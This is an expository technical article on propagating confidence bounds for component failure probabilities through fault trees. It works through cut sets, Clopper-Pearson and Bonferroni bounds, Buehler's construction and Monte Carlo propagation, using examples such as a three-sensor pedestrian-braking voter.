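# Propagating confidence-bounded component failure probabilities through fault trees

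## What does a fault tree compute, and what do tests say about its inputs?

Fault tree analysis is a reliability engineering method for finding which combinations of component failures cause a system to fail, and how probable such a combination is. An analyst starts from one unwanted outcome, such as a car that does not brake for a pedestrian, and works down through its possible causes to the failures of individual components. Engineers first used the method in 1961, on a missile launch control system, according to Jahanian's *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025). Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues report in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) that an early calculation for the Apollo programme gave such a low probability of mission success that NASA avoided quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986. The nuclear industry began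 to use such analysis after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

A fault tree computes a system's failure probability from the failure probabilities of its components. The component probabilities are usually estimated from limited tests, so their sampling error carries over to the system probability. The system probability also depends heavily on whether the components fail independently. Reliability engineers have worked on both problems for decades, but the problems take a new form when some components are trained, such as an object detector or a language model. The evidence for a trained component may be a bound from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that outputs a set of candidate answers and limits how often the set omits the true one.

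### A small tree

*Fuzzy Fault Trees* (Dang, Peterseim and colleagues, 2025) uses a small example. A road trip fails if both the phone and the car fail, and the car fails if the engine or the battery fails. The phone, engine and battery failures are the basic events, the component failures at the bottom of the tree, each with a probability per demand or per mission. The car failure is an intermediate event, and the trip failure is the top event.

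Gates connect the levels of a fault tree. The output of an AND gate occurs when all its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs when at least one does. *BDDs Strike Back* (Basgöze, Volk and colleagues, 2022) also defines a voting gate, whose output occurs when at least k of its inputs occur. This is an OR gate when k = 1 and an AND gate when k equals the number of inputs.

If 1 stands for "failed" and 0 for "working", the whole diagram amounts to a Boolean function, the structure function, which assigns a system state to every combination of component states. For the road trip it is

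phone ∧ (engine ∨ battery),

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Three components have eight possible combinations of states, and three of these end the trip: phone and engine failed, phone and battery failed, or everything failed. Any set of basic events that causes the top event is a cut set. A minimal cut set is one that stops being a cut set as soon as any member drops out. The road trip has two of them, {phone, engine} and {phone, battery}.

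Larger trees can be analyzed with a mechanical procedure, which Jahanian demonstrates on a safety shutdown system with two detection paths and two valves. The analyst writes the top gate in a table and repeatedly replaces each gate with its inputs. The inputs of an AND gate stay together in one row, while each input of an OR gate gets its own row. When only basic events remain, every row is a cut set, and the analyst deletes any row that contains another. Jahanian's system has seven minimal cut sets, all of them pairs. Stamatelatos and colleagues mention trees with more than a million minimal cut sets.

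Most of the theory requires a coherent tree, for which Jahanian gives three conditions. Every component must affect whether the system works for at least one combination of the other components' states. The system must work when all components work and fail when all have failed. The structure function must also be monotone, meaning that additional component failures never return a failed system to working. AND, OR and voting gates are all monotone, but a NOT gate can break this property.

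Jahanian gives the example of a gas pipe with an isolation valve that should close after a leak. If the valve closes while a separate relief valve is stuck, pressure builds up and the pipe ruptures beside a permanent source of ignition. Given a leak, a stuck relief valve and no spark downstream, a failure of the isolation valve therefore prevents the explosion. With every failure probability at 0.05, one of the standard upper bounds on the top-event probability is 0.002494, slightly below the exact value of 0.0025, so it is not a valid upper bound in this case.

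### From gates to a probability

If the inputs of a gate fail independently, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the output of an AND gate has probability

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

and the output of an OR gate has probability

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Dang and colleagues give the phone a failure probability of 0.8, the engine 0.1 and the battery 0.4. The car then fails with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46, and the trip with probability 0.8 × 0.46 = 0.368.

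The independence assumption matters much more for AND gates than for OR gates. For any two events, the probability that both occur is P(A) × P(B given A). If B always accompanies A, this equals P(A), which for rare failures is far larger than P(A) × P(B). For an OR gate, Stamatelatos and colleagues point out that the sum P(A) + P(B) is never too low, whatever the dependence. Assuming independence without justification is therefore most dangerous where designers have added redundancy, which AND gates represent.

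Software often calculates from the minimal cut sets instead of going gate by gate. It multiplies the probabilities within each set and adds up the products, which is called the rare-event approximation. For the road trip it gives 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.40. This is higher than the exact 0.368 because the case in which all three components fail belongs to both cut sets and is counted twice. That case has probability 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.032, and subtracting it gives the exact figure. With many cut sets, the full correction, called inclusion-exclusion, has to cover all pairs, triples and so on, and soon becomes unmanageable. In a coherent tree the uncorrected sum is never too low. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider it accurate while basic-event probabilities stay below about 0.1, and recommend a better method once the sum itself exceeds 0.1.

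### When a basic event occurs twice

The same trip can be written in the equivalent Boolean form (phone ∧ engine) ∨ (phone ∧ battery), where the phone appears twice. Working up from the bottom, the two AND gates give 0.08 and 0.32, and the OR gate gives 1 − 0.92 × 0.68 = 0.3744 instead of 0.368. The results differ because the OR formula assumes independent inputs, and these two share a phone.

Here the error is small and on the safe side, but under an AND gate it can be large and understate the probability of failure. Suppose two redundant channels each fail if their own sensor fails or if a shared power supply fails, and each of the three components has a failure probability of 0.001. Gate-by-gate arithmetic gives about 0.002 for each channel and about 4 × 10⁻⁶ for the pair. But the power supply alone can disable both channels, so the true probability that both fail is just over 0.001, about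 250 times higher. Mistakenly entering one component failure in the tree under two names has the same effect. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that an AND gate will then treat a single failure as a double one.

The cure is to settle the state of the repeated event before calculating anything that depends on it. For any event x with probability pₓ,

P(top) = pₓ × P(top, given x failed) + (1 − pₓ) × P(top, given x works).

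In the power supply example, the Shannon decomposition splits the calculation by whether the supply fails. The top event is certain if the supply fails, and otherwise occurs only if both sensors fail. Its probability is therefore 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.000001, or about 0.001001.

A binary decision diagram applies the same split to one basic event after another, in a fixed order, and merges branches that continue identically. Each path from the top of the diagram to an end marked 1 describes one way for the system to fail. No two of these paths can happen together, so their probabilities add without correction. For a system that fails if C fails or if A and B both fail, one possible diagram has three such paths: A works and C fails; A and B both fail; or A fails, B works and C fails.

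Exact computation is NP-hard in general, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every tree, and the size of a diagram depends on the order of its events. Still, the approach works well in practice. Basgöze and colleagues benchmarked their implementation on 215 trees, the largest with 1,567 basic events, and found it competitive with existing tools.

The decomposition also shows how errors in the inputs affect the output. With the other probabilities held fixed, the top-event probability is linear in pₓ, and its slope is the difference between the two conditional probabilities. Reliability engineers call this slope the Birnbaum importance of x, and it is never negative in a coherent tree. In the road trip example, the slope is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for the battery and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for the engine. An error of 0.01 in the battery's probability therefore changes the top-event probability by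 0.0072, and the same error in the engine's probability changes it by 0.0048.

For most trees, then, the arithmetic is sound. Stamatelatos and colleagues remark that even a sum over an incomplete list of cut sets is generally accurate to two significant figures, whereas the basic-event probabilities in the sum typically are not.

### Chance and ignorance

A basic-event probability involves both aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them in the usual way. The paper describes how BMW assessed its first driving system that lets the driver look away from the road. Aleatory uncertainty is chance in the events themselves, such as whether the brakes fail on a particular demand. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of a fixed quantity, such as the probability that the brakes fail. Collecting data reduces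 this ignorance but does not make a brake failure any less likely.

Werling and colleagues add that the two kinds of uncertainty are sometimes hard to distinguish and that the distinction matters little, because probability theory can propagate both into a risk estimate. That holds once someone has chosen a probability distribution for the unknown quantity. When a component has failed twice or never, that choice can matter a good deal, and it causes much of the disagreement among the methods for propagating uncertainty.

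The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) divides epistemic uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty in its *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009). An unknown failure probability is parameter uncertainty, the only kind that the statistics of component tests address. Doubt about whether two components fail independently is model uncertainty, and the possibility that the tree omits a cause of failure is completeness uncertainty. Stamatelatos and colleagues call results of 10⁻⁹ or lower "fictitious" because of incompleteness. In their view, such a figure generally means that the analyst has missed more likely routes to the top event.

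### What a clean record is worth

The obvious estimate of a failure probability is the number of failures divided by the number of tests. This gives zero for components that have never failed in testing, which are the ones engineers most want to use. Breitung and Maes, in *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, describe a Canadian broadcast of June 2013 in which an advocate called the safety of certain gas pipeline joints "absolute" because nobody had ever reported a failure there. An opponent replied that the risk could be very small but never zero. It is more useful to estimate how small the risk is and state the confidence in that estimate.

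Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, gave the answer that is still standard. They proposed limits for an unknown proportion such that, over repeated samples, the statement "the proportion lies between these limits" is correct in a specified share of cases. For safety only the upper limit matters. Suppose a component fails x times in n independent tests, each with the same unknown failure probability p. The one-sided upper bound U is the value of p at which a record this good or better, meaning x failures or fewer, would have probability exactly δ:

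P(at most x failures in n tests, if p = U) = δ.

For any p above U, the probability of a count as low as the observed one or lower is below δ. The bound is therefore wrong only when the tests produce a count that is this improbably low under the true p. All such counts together have probability below δ, so the bound is wrong in at most a share δ of repeated samples. U can be computed as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x, the form that *Optimal finite-copy readout of three-qubit entanglement with state retention* (2026) uses for quantum measurements.

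With no failures the equation needs no software. A component with failure probability U passes all n tests with probability (1 − U)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δ gives

U = 1 − δ^(1/n).

For large n this is close to ln(1/δ)/n. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln 20 is 2.996, so the bound is about 3/n, known as the rule of three. A thousand clean tests therefore support a bound of 0.003. Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* that a detector of AI text must check 2,995 human-written documents without a false alarm before the bound drops below 0.001.

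Mandap and colleagues also note that such a bound does not give a probability that p lies below U, since that would require a prior distribution for p. The tester has to fix n in advance, and someone who keeps testing until the record looks good enough needs a different procedure. The tests must also be independent draws from the conditions of use, and documents by the same author, or a thousand encounters on one sunny afternoon, may not be.

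When these conditions hold, the guarantee is exact, meaning it needs no large-sample approximation. It is also conservative, because failure counts are whole numbers and the bound's error rate can therefore be below 5%. Suppose the true failure probability is 0.004 and n is 1,000. The 95% upper bound is 0.0030 after no failures and 0.0047 after one, so it falls below the true value only if the component never fails, which happens in 1.8% of samples. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that some regulators insist on exact intervals because of the guarantee, though these intervals are wider. Recent papers apply the same mathematics to learned systems. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) applies the lower bound to the success rate of AI agents on whole missions, and *COIN* (2025) applies the upper bound to the error rate of answers from foundation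 models.

### Three sensors and a vote

Werling and colleagues open their account of BMW's framework with the example of a car that has three sensors, a camera, a lidar and a radar, and brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of them detect one. An error by one sensor alone, whether a false detection or a miss, therefore cannot cause a wrong braking decision. In the fault tree, the basic events are the three sensors' misses, the top event is the failure to brake, and a voting gate with k = 2 connects them. Each pair of misses is a minimal cut set, so each miss appears in two cut sets.

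In 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. These numbers are illustrative, and Werling and colleagues say they gave up some realism for clarity. To allow for the limited data, they use a Bayesian estimate that treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before the tests. After x misses in n encounters, this uniform prior gives a beta posterior with parameters x + 1 and n − x + 1, whose mean is (x + 1)/(n + 2).

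| Sensor | Misses in 1,000 | Observed share | Posterior mean | 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/1002 ≈ 0.0010 | 0.0030 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.001 | 2/1002 ≈ 0.0020 | 0.0047 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.002 | 3/1002 ≈ 0.0030 | 0.0063 |

(A later example in the same paper prints the three posterior means as 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 × 10⁻⁴. This is a slip by a factor of ten, as the fractions show, and in a system that needs two misses to fail it would grow to a factor of a hundred.)

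The Shannon decomposition yields the voter's formula. If sensor 1 misses, the system fails when at least one of the other two misses, and if sensor 1 detects the pedestrian, both others have to miss. Under independence this comes to

p = p₁(p₂ + p₃ − p₂p₃) + (1 − p₁)p₂p₃ = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃.

With the posterior means, p is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The last term is negligible, so the rare-event sum gives almost the same result. The pair of sensors 2 and 3 contributes more than half of the total.

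The choice of estimate affects the result far more than the choice of formula. If Werling and colleagues had used the observed share of failures for each component, sensor 1 would have had a failure probability of zero, two of the three cut sets would have dropped out, and the voter's failure probability would have been 2 × 10⁻⁶, less than a fifth of the published figure. They warn against using the observed share in further calculations for this reason. Breitung and Maes also prefer a Bayesian estimator, after comparing the common approaches to zero-failure data.

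Testing components separately requires less data than testing the whole system. By the same Bayesian formula, testing the braking system only as a whole would take about 91,000 stops without a failure to reach an estimate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Werling and colleagues round this to 10⁵ and describe a hundredfold reduction in data. However, they are comparing estimates, not confidence bounds. By the rule of three, a 95% confidence bound of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ on the whole system would require about 270,000 stops without a failure.

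The published figure, 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, is also a mean. Inserting the sensors' mean probabilities gives exactly the mean of the voter's failure probability, because the formula is linear in each sensor's probability and the example treats the three posterior distributions as independent. The result doesn't show how widely the plausible values spread around that mean. For the single sensors, the 95% bounds are two to three times the means. The figure also depends on a uniform prior, on the 1,000 encounters resembling those the car will meet, and on the sensors missing pedestrians independently. Werling and colleagues assume independence for a first analysis because camera, lidar and radar work on different physical principles. The three counts don't show whether the one pedestrian that sensor 2 missed was also one of the two that sensor 3 missed. If so, the voter failed once in 1,000 encounters,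 about ninety times as often as calculated. The figure alone therefore doesn't show how far above it the true probability might lie, or how much of it comes from the tests and how much from the assumption of independence.

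## What bound on the system follows from bounds on its components?

An analyst can insert an upper bound on each component's failure probability into the fault tree and calculate as usual. If the tree is coherent and the basic events are independent, the result is an upper bound on the top-event probability whenever every component bound holds. However, several 95% bounds all hold at once less often than any one of them holds alone.

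### Inserting every upper bound

The method works because raising a component's failure probability never lowers the top-event probability in a coherent tree, where an additional failure never repairs the system. The slope of the top-event probability in each component probability, called the Birnbaum importance, is therefore never negative. The slope also cannot exceed 1, because it is a difference between two probabilities. If a component's bound exceeds its true probability by some amount, that excess raises the top-event bound by at most the same amount.

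Raising the component probabilities from their unknown true values to their upper bounds never lowers the top-event probability, so the result is at least as high as the true value. Within the bounds, the top-event probability is therefore highest when every component is at its upper bound. This holds even for the voter's formula, which ends in −2p₁p₂p₃. Upper bounds belong in the subtracted term too, because the expression as a whole rises with each probability.

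In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to three language models that extract hazard statements from chemical safety pages and vote on the result. For substances with several hazard statements, they put the models' failure probabilities at 0.0003 to 0.026, 0.102 to 0.129 and 0.423 to 0.437. They count the vote as failed when at least two models fail, and allow a probability of 0.001 that the voting step fails. The three lower ends give a system failure probability of 0.044 and the three upper ends give 0.069, and no combination of values within the models' ranges can give a result outside these limits. But the models' ranges come from varying a Bayesian prior and leave out sampling error, so the system's range has no confidence level.

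If the tree is not coherent, the worst corner may not be the one with every component at its upper bound. In the gas pipe example, where the isolation valve can cause an explosion by closing, the explosion may be most probable when the valve's failure probability is low, so the analyst also needs a lower bound for the valve. Li (2026), in *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability*, points out that the maximum still lies at some corner, because the top-event probability is linear in each component probability. But a tree with d components has 2ᵈ corners, and the analyst no longer knows in advance which one gives the maximum.

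### What several bounds cost in confidence

A 95% bound is wrong in at most 5% of repeated samples. At least one of three such bounds is therefore wrong in at most 5% + 5% + 5% = 15% of samples, and the share reaches 15% only if no two are ever wrong in the same sample. All three therefore hold with at least 85% confidence. The sensors' separate 95% bounds are about 3.0, 4.7 and 6.3 misses per thousand pedestrians. Putting these into the voter's formula gives 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, a bound for which this argument justifies 85% confidence, not 95%.

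To get back to 95%, the analyst has to raise the confidence level of each component's bound. The Bonferroni method divides δ among the components. With an equal split, each sensor gets 0.05/3, so its bound must hold with 98.3% confidence. The sensor bounds rise to 4.1, 6.0 and 7.7 per thousand, and the voter's bound to about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, roughly nine times the mean of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ that Werling and colleagues published for the same counts.

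Bonferroni bounds add up the error probabilities of the component bounds. This requires no assumption about how the errors are related, so the bounds remain valid even if one set of tests produced all the counts. If the test results of the three components are independent, the Šidák correction can instead multiply the probabilities that the bounds hold. Three bounds that are each wrong with probability δ′ then all hold with probability (1 − δ′)³. Setting this to 0.95 gives δ′ = 0.01695 instead of 0.01667, which lowers the voter's bound by less than 1%. This improvement is too small to justify the extra assumption, particularly if all three sensors were tested on the same 1,000 pedestrians.

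With a Bonferroni correction, the data used to bound the components' failure probabilities need not be independent. The voter's formula still relies on the sensors missing pedestrians independently, however δ is divided among the bounds.

The split need not be equal, as long as the analyst fixes it before seeing the results. In the example of two redundant channels with a shared power supply, suppose the supply and both sensors have each passed 1,000 tests. An equal split gives a 95% bound of 0.0041 on the failure of both channels. Nearly all of this comes from the supply, whose failure alone can disable both channels. If δ = 0.05 is instead split into 0.048 for the supply and 0.001 for each sensor, the supply's bound falls and the sensors' bounds nearly double. The system bound still falls to 0.0031, because the sensors' bounds enter only as a product.

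Ferson, Balch and colleagues (2013), in *Computing with Confidence*, consider corrections of this kind rarely workable. They cite US Environmental Protection Agency guidance that tells risk analysts to use the upper end of a 95% interval for a pollutant's mean concentration. They accept this when sampling error matters for only one variable, but not when an analyst combines several. The confidence that seven 95% intervals all contain their true values is below 70% if the intervals are independent, and may be as low as 65% if they are not. Keeping 95% confidence overall requires more than 99% for each interval, and intervals often widen considerably as the confidence level rises.

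Dividing δ loosens bounds on failure probabilities less than this suggests. After n clean tests of each of m components, the Bonferroni bound for one component is about ln(m/δ)/n. At δ = 0.05, the numerator is 3.0 for one component, 4.1 for three and 7.6 for a hundred. Most of the looseness in the system bound comes from evaluating it at the corner, where every component's failure probability equals its upper bound. If the sensors' true failure probabilities lay there, each sensor would have had a 1 in 60 chance of doing as well as it did. With independent tests, the chance of all three doing so well would have been 1 in 216,000. The data thus rule out the corner far more firmly than a 95% bound requires.

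### Buehler's construction

A less wasteful method is to analyze all the component results together. According to *Buehler confidence regions and the comparison of diagnostic tests* (Dinev, 2015), Robert Buehler presented this method in 1957 for a product of binomial success probabilities. If "success" stands for a component failure, an AND gate computes this product.

1. Before testing, put all possible datasets in order, from the least to the most favourable for the system.
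2. After testing, collect the observed dataset and every dataset that is at least as favourable.
3. For each combination of component probabilities, calculate how probable it is that the tests produce a dataset in this collection. Keep the combination if the answer exceeds δ.
4. Report the worst system reliability among the combinations kept.

With one component and datasets ordered by the number of failures, the result is the Clopper-Pearson bound. With several components, step 3 discards the corner used in the Bonferroni calculation because the observed record would be far too improbable there.

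Li gives a small example, stated in terms of reliability, which is one minus the failure probability. A system needs both of its components to work. One has passed all of its 6 tests and the other all of its 8, and the engineer wants a lower limit on the system's reliability at 90% confidence, so δ is 0.1. No dataset is more favourable than this one, so the collection in step 2 contains only the observed record. If the components have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, this record has probability r₁⁶r₂⁸, and step 3 keeps the pairs for which

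r₁⁶r₂⁸ > 0.1.

Step 4 is to find the smallest product r₁r₂ among them. Since r₂ is at most 1, r₁⁶r₂⁸ is never more than (r₁r₂)⁶. The product must therefore exceed 0.1^(1/6), or 0.681. It comes arbitrarily close to this value when the second component is perfect and all the unreliability is in the first, which had fewer tests. Six successful tests of the complete system would give the same limit.

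The Bonferroni method allows each component an error probability of 0.05 and multiplies the two limits, which gives 0.417. When both components are at their limits, the probability of seeing no failures is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, one-fortieth of the 0.10 threshold. Li also reports a case with some failures and the product of two ordinary 90% limits. That product guarantees only 81% joint confidence when the tests are independent.

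| Successful tests | Bonferroni limit | Product of separate 90% limits | Buehler limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 and 8 of 8 | 0.417 | 0.511 | 0.681 |
| 4 of 6 and 7 of 8 | 0.144 | 0.198 | 0.315 |

Buehler's limit is higher even than the product that leaves out the correction, and it has the full 90% guarantee.

By the coverage theorem, the reported limit exceeds the system's true reliability in at most a share δ of repeated samples, whatever the true combination θ of component probabilities. If the analyst keeps θ in step 3, the worst reliability in step 4 is no higher than the reliability under θ, so the limit is correct. The limit can therefore be wrong only if the analyst discards θ, which happens when the observed dataset and all those at least as favourable have a total probability of at most δ under θ. The least favourable dataset that leads the analyst to discard θ meets this condition,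 so it and all datasets at least as favourable have a total probability of at most δ. These include every dataset that leads the analyst to discard θ, so the analyst discards θ with probability at most δ.

No limit that respects the same order and meets the coverage requirement can be higher than Buehler's for any dataset. Suppose another limit that respects the order is higher for some dataset. It then exceeds the reliability under some combination that step 3 keeps. It must be at least as high for every more favourable dataset, so it exceeds that reliability for those too. Under that combination, the original dataset and the more favourable ones have a total probability above δ, so the limit fails the coverage requirement.

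Lloyd and Kabaila (2003), in *On the Optimality and Limitations of Buehler Bounds*, describe Buehler bounds as central to reliability theory and virtually unknown to other statisticians. They found that the original construction is not well defined in general and needs a slight modification. Dinev lists a long series of papers on the method, including one from 2010 that reinvented it.

### Clean records

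If no component has failed in any test, the calculation is often simple enough to do by hand, and the resulting bound can be much lower than Bonferroni's. Suppose a system needs all of its 100 components to work, and each has passed 1,000 tests. The Bonferroni method gives a 95% upper bound of 0.53 on the system's failure probability, which is too high to be useful. Li's formula for a series system with no observed failures depends only on the smallest number of tests run on any component, and gives 0.0030.

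Suppose none of the voter's three sensors had missed any of its 1,000 pedestrians, and the order places this record alone at the top. Step 3 then keeps the combinations in which the three miss probabilities add up to less than about 0.0030. Among these, the voter's failure probability is highest, at 3.0 × 10⁻⁶, when each sensor's miss probability is 0.0010. The Bonferroni bound for the same record is 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, about seventeen times higher.

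Both figures assume that the sensors miss pedestrians independently. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, drop this assumption. They had software in mind, where a defect in a shared specification can make different programs fail on the same inputs. Like Buehler, they keep every possibility under which a clean record is not too improbable, but they also let the components fail together in any pattern. They prove that the worst pattern puts all the failure probability on a single minimal cut set, whose members always fail together. For a coherent system the resulting bound is

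ln(1/δ) / N_min,

where N_min is the number of tests on the members of a minimal cut set, added up for whichever cut set has the fewest. Every cut set of the voter has two sensors and therefore 2,000 tests, so the 95% bound is about 0.0015. That is five hundred times the bound under independence.

The formula requires separate tests for each component. If two sensors share a defect, testing each on a different set of 1,000 pedestrians gives 2,000 chances to detect it. Testing all three sensors on the same 1,000 pedestrians gives only 1,000 chances, so the bound doubles to 0.0030.

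The least-tested cut set determines the bound, so the way engineers distribute their tests also matters. Bishop and Povyakalo consider a system that fails if component 1 fails or if components 2 and 3 both fail. Dividing 3,000 tests equally among the components gives a bound of 0.003. With 1,500 tests for component 1 and 750 for each of the others, both cut sets have 1,500 tests and the bound falls to 0.002. Their later paper, *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022), uses linear programming to find the best distribution for any structure.

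### Which dataset is more favourable?

Once some components have failed, the analyst has to decide how to rank mixed records, such as whether it is better for the voter if the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians or 1 each. The coverage theorem holds for any ranking fixed in advance, but a poor ranking can make the limit too loose to be useful.

A natural choice, which Li makes, is to rank the datasets by the system reliability calculated from the observed shares of successes. For the voter, this order gives a loose bound, because the estimated failure probability is zero whenever two sensors have no misses, regardless of the third sensor's record. A record of 0, 0 and 1,000 misses therefore ranks above the actual record of 0, 1 and 2. Suppose that the third sensor never works and that the other two have miss probabilities adding up to just under 0.0030. The probability that the tests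 record no misses for those two is then above 5%, so step 3 keeps this combination. Since the third sensor always misses, a miss by either of the others defeats the vote, and the voter fails with a probability of almost 0.0030. Buehler's bound for this order is thus at least thirty times as high as the Bonferroni bound of 1.0 × 10⁻⁴. No better bound is possible with this order, because it disregards nearly everything the tests showed about the third sensor.

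Ranking the datasets by their Bonferroni bounds avoids the problem. Buehler's bound is the tightest valid bound that respects a given ranking. The Bonferroni bound is valid and respects this ranking by definition, so Buehler's bound is never looser. Kabaila (2001), in *Better Buehler confidence limits*, proved that in large samples, ranking by an approximate upper limit on the system's failure probability gives a less conservative bound than ranking by a point estimate. Kabaila and Lloyd (2003), in *The efficiency of Buehler confidence limits*, extended this result by showing that, among a wide class of rankings, the most efficient in large samples is ranking by an approximate upper limit.

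No theory identifies one order as best for every dataset. Learned-Miller and Bissias (2026), in *On the admissibility of bounds on the mean*, study the same construction for lower bounds on the mean of a distribution with finitely many known values. They prove that with two or more observations there are always at least two valid bounds that cannot be improved for one dataset without being worsened for another. Some orders, however, can be improved without worsening any bound. If two neighbouring datasets have the same bound, swapping them leaves one bound unchanged and sometimes improves the other.

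The interval can also get longer as the point estimate of reliability rises, as examples in *A comment on Buehler optimal confidence bounds for series systems reliability* (1991) show. Choosing the most favorable of several orders after the tests invalidates the guarantee, even if the first order gave an odd result like this. Li notes that an analyst can compare several orders by dividing δ among them before the tests, as the Bonferroni method does among components.

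### Computing the limit without overstating it

Most cases have no formula, so a computer has to search for the worst reliability in step 4. The limit is the minimum reliability over all combinations that satisfy the condition in step 3. An ordinary optimiser that stops too early or finds only a local minimum returns a number that is too high, and the engineer then claims more reliability than the data support.

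In Li's example with 6 and 8 successes, a search might stop at reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.85. The probability of no failures is then 0.85¹⁴, or 0.103, so the pair satisfies the condition, and its product is 0.7225. If the true reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.9, however, their product is 0.72, and the components pass all their tests in 11.3% of samples. The reported limit is too high in every one of these samples, so the supposed 90% limit has a coverage of at most 88.7%. A better search among equal reliabilities would still give 0.720 instead of the correct limit of 0.681.

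Li's remedy is branch-and-bound, a standard technique of global optimisation that draws conclusions about whole regions at once. The algorithm starts with the square of all possible pairs of reliabilities and divides it into smaller and smaller boxes. The monotone-corner argument makes each box cheap to assess. The lowest system reliability in a box is at its lower corner, and the probability of data at least as favourable as those observed is highest at its upper corner. The algorithm can therefore discard a box for either of two reasons:

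- Even at the upper corner, the probability is below δ, so the box contains no combination that step 3 would keep.
- Even at the lower corner, the system reliability is no lower than that of an acceptable combination already found, so the box cannot improve on it.

The algorithm halves the remaining boxes along their longest side and repeats the test. The number to report is the lowest reliability at the lower corner of any remaining box, or the reliability of the best acceptable combination found so far if that is lower. This number can never exceed the true limit. It starts at zero and rises as the boxes shrink, so stopping early yields a weaker but still valid claim. The gap between this number and the reliability of the best acceptable combination shows how much precision a longer run could still gain.

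For the clean record, Li's program needed 184 subdivisions and about 6 milliseconds to narrow the gap to less than 0.00001. The record with 4 of 6 and 7 of 8 successes took 2,904 subdivisions and about 0.3 seconds. Adding random searches for better combinations only made the program slower. Li also calculated the limit for all 63 possible outcomes of 6 and 8 tests. For a nominal 90%, the exact coverage was 94.1% at one pair of true reliabilities and 100% at two others, so the limits are still conservative in such small samples. Even a perfect record gives a limit of only 0.681, so the limit can never exceed the true reliability of a system whose true reliability is 0.72.

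These tests cover one single-component problem and three two-component series systems. Li's theory extends to bridge networks, components with dependent failures and data on component lifetimes, but the numerical study includes none of these. Li calls the number of components the main unresolved constraint, because each additional component adds a dimension to the search and multiplies the number of possible datasets. Three sensors with 1,000 tests each have about a billion possible datasets. *Transform-Resampled Double Bootstrap Percentile with Applications in System Reliability Assessment* (2025) says that Buehler's original limit applies only to simple structures with few binomial components. It says that reliability engineers have therefore widely turned to large-sample approximations, although their samples are often small.

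## What does Monte Carlo propagation of parameter uncertainty deliver?

Monte Carlo propagation gives a probability distribution for the system's failure probability, whereas the methods of the previous section give a single bound. The analyst assigns a distribution to each component's unknown failure probability. A computer then repeatedly draws a value for each component from these distributions and uses the fault tree to calculate the system's failure probability. This works for trees far too large for Buehler's construction, but the analyst has to supply a distribution for every component, including those that have never failed.

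### Drawing probabilities, not failures

The algorithm is short:

1. Draw one failure probability for each component from its distribution.
2. Evaluate the tree with these values, which gives one value of the top-event probability.
3. Repeat many times and sort the results.
4. Report their average as the mean, and the value that 95% of them fall below as the 95th percentile.

For the three-sensor voter, the uniform prior gave beta posteriors with parameters (1, 1001), (2, 1000) and (3, 999). One pass might draw miss probabilities of 0.0004, 0.0031 and 0.0022, which give a voter failure probability of 8.9 × 10⁻⁶. Over many passes, the average approaches the published mean of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The simulation adds the spread around that mean, with a 95th percentile of about 3.0 × 10⁻⁵, nearly three times the mean.

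That is about half of the 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ obtained by inserting the sensors' separate 95% bounds, and less than a third of the Bonferroni bound. The simulation gives little weight to cases where all three sensors are at their limits, because independent draws seldom produce them. The next section discusses whether such a percentile can also serve as a confidence bound.

A simulation of the failures themselves would instead draw at random which sensors miss each simulated pedestrian. At a failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, it would need about nine million simulated pedestrians to bring the standard error down to 10% of that probability. The voter's formula gives the same probability in one line, so simulating failures only makes sense where no formula exists, for example when repairs or the order of failures matter.

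In that case the analyst needs two nested loops. The outer loop draws a set of component probabilities, which represents epistemic uncertainty. The inner loop holds that set fixed and simulates many demands, which represents aleatory uncertainty. The share of demands that fail is one value of the system's failure probability. With 10,000 outer draws and nine million demands per draw, simulating the voter would require 90 billion demands.

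Merging the loops, so that component probabilities are drawn afresh for every demand, loses the spread in the failure probability. The share of failures still converges to the mean, 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, but the output looks the same for a voter known to fail once in 91,000 demands and for one that might well fail once in 33,000. *The Creation of Puffin, the Automatic Uncertainty Compiler* (2021), which presents a tool for adding uncertainty calculations to existing code, lists this confusion of epistemic and aleatory uncertainty among the limitations of simple Monte Carlo.

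### Where the distributions come from

For components with test counts, the usual choice is a beta distribution. If the prior is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, then after x failures in n tests the posterior has parameters a + x and b + n − x, and its mean is

(a + x)/(a + b + n).

The prior thus acts like a + b earlier tests, of which a were failures. The uniform prior has a = b = 1, and the Jeffreys prior, another common way to express ignorance, has a = b = 0.5. The difference of half a failure matters when the tests have produced no failures. After 1,000 clean tests, the uniform prior gives a mean of 0.0010 and a 95th percentile of 0.0030, while the Jeffreys prior gives 0.0005 and 0.0019.

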